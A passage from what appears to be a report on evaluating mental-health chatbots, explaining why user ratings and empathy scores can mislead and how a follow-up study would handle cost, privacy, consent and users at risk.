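- **Short-term relief doesn't last.** UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 new university students. A supportive chatbot expressed more empathy than human texting partners did, and improved students' mood more than keeping a journal. But only students who texted another student became less lonely. A judge that scored empathy would have preferred the chatbot.
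- **Scores bunch at the maximum.** At least a quarter of Lumy's users gave the bond the highest possible score. A better version could not have raised their ratings, so the team would need harder questions.
- **Useful but uncomfortable steps get low ratings.** The team can mark conversations in which the chatbot suggested something difficult, such as facing a fear, and compare their ratings with later outcomes. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, people felt slightly worse after discussing a personal problem than after discussing hobbies, but the difference was gone at follow-up. Personal conversations brought no lasting benefit there either, so the trial doesn't show that discomfort is useful. It does show that a score taken right after a chat can penalize a topic for a temporary effect.
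- **Ratings follow usage more closely than outcomes do.** In *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, all four measures of how much people used Ash predicted their alliance ratings at week 4. Improvements in functioning were associated mainly with how consistently they used it.

### Cost, privacy and consent

Following existing users is fairly cheap. Three ten-minute questionnaires at $20 an hour cost $10 per person, or $10,000 for 1,000 people. Recruiting people to talk with a chatbot costs more. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) was a five-day trial of personalized models with 992 participants. It paid $20 an hour for an intake survey and five sessions of about 26 minutes, plus a $4 bonus, which is roughly $56 per person, or $55,000 in total, before recruitment fees. Open recruitment can also attract false accounts.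 Hull and colleagues advertised on social media and excluded 563 of 1,808 user records as potentially fraudulent.

The study creates sensitive records because the team has to link each person's ratings, symptoms and contact details. The team can leave out transcripts unless it is also testing an AI judge, since it doesn't need them to test user ratings. It can also store contact details separately and delete them after the last follow-up.

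The team should tell users before they start that it is comparing versions, what it will record, and that it may contact them after they leave. Users should be able to refuse without losing access to the service. Asking permission affects who takes part. In Hull and colleagues' records, 344 people declined. At the end of their study, Akbulut and colleagues told everyone, including people who had left early, which version they had used and let them have their data deleted.

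Teams also need a plan for users who are in danger. The PHQ-9 asks about thoughts of suicide, so a team that uses it has to be ready to respond to the answers. Schläpfer and colleagues left out the question about suicide and excluded people with suicidal thoughts. Luettgau and colleagues had a second model screen every reply for harmful advice and gave participants information about mental health support. These precautions are sensible, but a trial that excludes people at high risk can't show whether a good rating from one of them means that the chatbot helped.
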